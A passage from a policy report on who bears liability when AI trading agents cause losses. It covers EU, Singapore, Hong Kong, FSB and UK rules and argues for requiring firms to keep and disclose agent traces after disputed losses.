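| International | None specific to agents | Financial Stability Board's draft practices |

Most of the binding rules apply to agents because they apply to trading by any method. The EU's AI Act is specific to AI, but its list of high-risk uses in finance includes only credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, not trading. From 9 December 2026, EU countries must apply a new product liability law that treats software as a product. It covers injury and damage to property or data but not purely financial losses, so an investor couldn't use it to recover a trading loss.

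In January 2026, Singapore published a voluntary framework for agentic AI that covers every industry. It advises organisations to limit an agent's powers in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, build in technical controls and help users act responsibly. Hong Kong's securities regulator is more specific about investment advice. In a 2024 circular, it classifies a language model's investment recommendations as a high-risk use and expects a person to check them before they reach the client.

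The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of financial regulators in major economies. In June 2026, it proposed 12 practices that financial firms could adopt for AI (FSB, 2026). The subjects covered include accountability, risk assessment and human oversight, according to Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026). The first four practices concern governance across the whole firm, including the role of the board, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI* (2026). The FSB issued the practices as a consultation draft and asked whether they strike the right balance between AI in general and newer forms such as agents. It published the responses in August (FSB, 2026). Even a final version wouldn't bind firms unless national authorities adopted it.

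Guidance can still affect who pays. A firm that ignored widely accepted advice to keep a kill switch would find it harder to show that it had taken reasonable care. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's draft legal statement could also become influential. The taskforce, a group of legal experts, opened a consultation on it in January 2026, according to LexisNexis. Its statements don't bind courts, but the Singapore Court of Appeal discussed an earlier one on cryptoassets in *Quoine*.

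### The case for keeping the existing rules

The SEC dealt with AXA Rosenberg, Two Sigma and Rimar without a special law on AI. In each case, an identifiable firm had made promises to investors and owed them duties. The same would be true of a firm that ran a language-model agent. If liability depended on whether software counted as an "AI agent", firms would have reason to argue over the label, and the definition could become outdated within a year.

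In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (April 2026) defended the UK's approach of applying the same rules to every technology. She reported that many respondents to a 2022 discussion paper saw no regulatory barriers to adopting AI safely. This is weak evidence that the rules protect clients, because rules that don't hinder firms from adopting AI can still leave a harmed client with no remedy.

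### The case for new ones

By June, Breeden was more open to change. She said that relying on a person to approve every agent action "is unlikely to be realistic" and that better accountability frameworks might be necessary. She did not propose releasing firms from responsibility. If people can't practically approve each trade, regulators need to explain what else counts as a reasonable step, such as tests, limits or response times. They could do much of this through guidance under existing law.

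Guidance can't easily deal with a supplier outside the regulators' authority. If a developer's faulty update causes losses at 100 firms, each firm may owe its clients compensation while the developer owes very little. The UK has a regime for overseeing critical suppliers to the financial system, and a parliamentary committee wanted the government to bring major AI and cloud providers into it by the end of 2026. As of April, the government hadn't designated any supplier under it.

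Existing liability rules also do little for investors when many agents crash a market together while each stays within its limits. No firm has broken its mandate, so the investors may have nobody to claim compensation from. A market-wide kill switch might reduce such losses, but it would need new powers or exchange rules.

The strongest argument for a new rule is that a client usually has to prove that a control failed, while the firm holds the trace that would show it. AXA Rosenberg's clients could see poor returns but not that part of the model was disabled. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a law that would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a fault had caused the harm. The Commission dropped the proposal in 2025.

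A narrower rule could require any firm that gives an agent authority over capital to keep a trace and show it to the client after a disputed loss. If the trace were missing, the firm would have to prove that its controls had worked. The Basel Committee similarly counts a day with missing figures as a failure of a bank's risk model. The rule would sometimes make a firm pay for a prediction loss because its records were missing. That seems fairer than leaving the loss with the client, who had no way to preserve the records.
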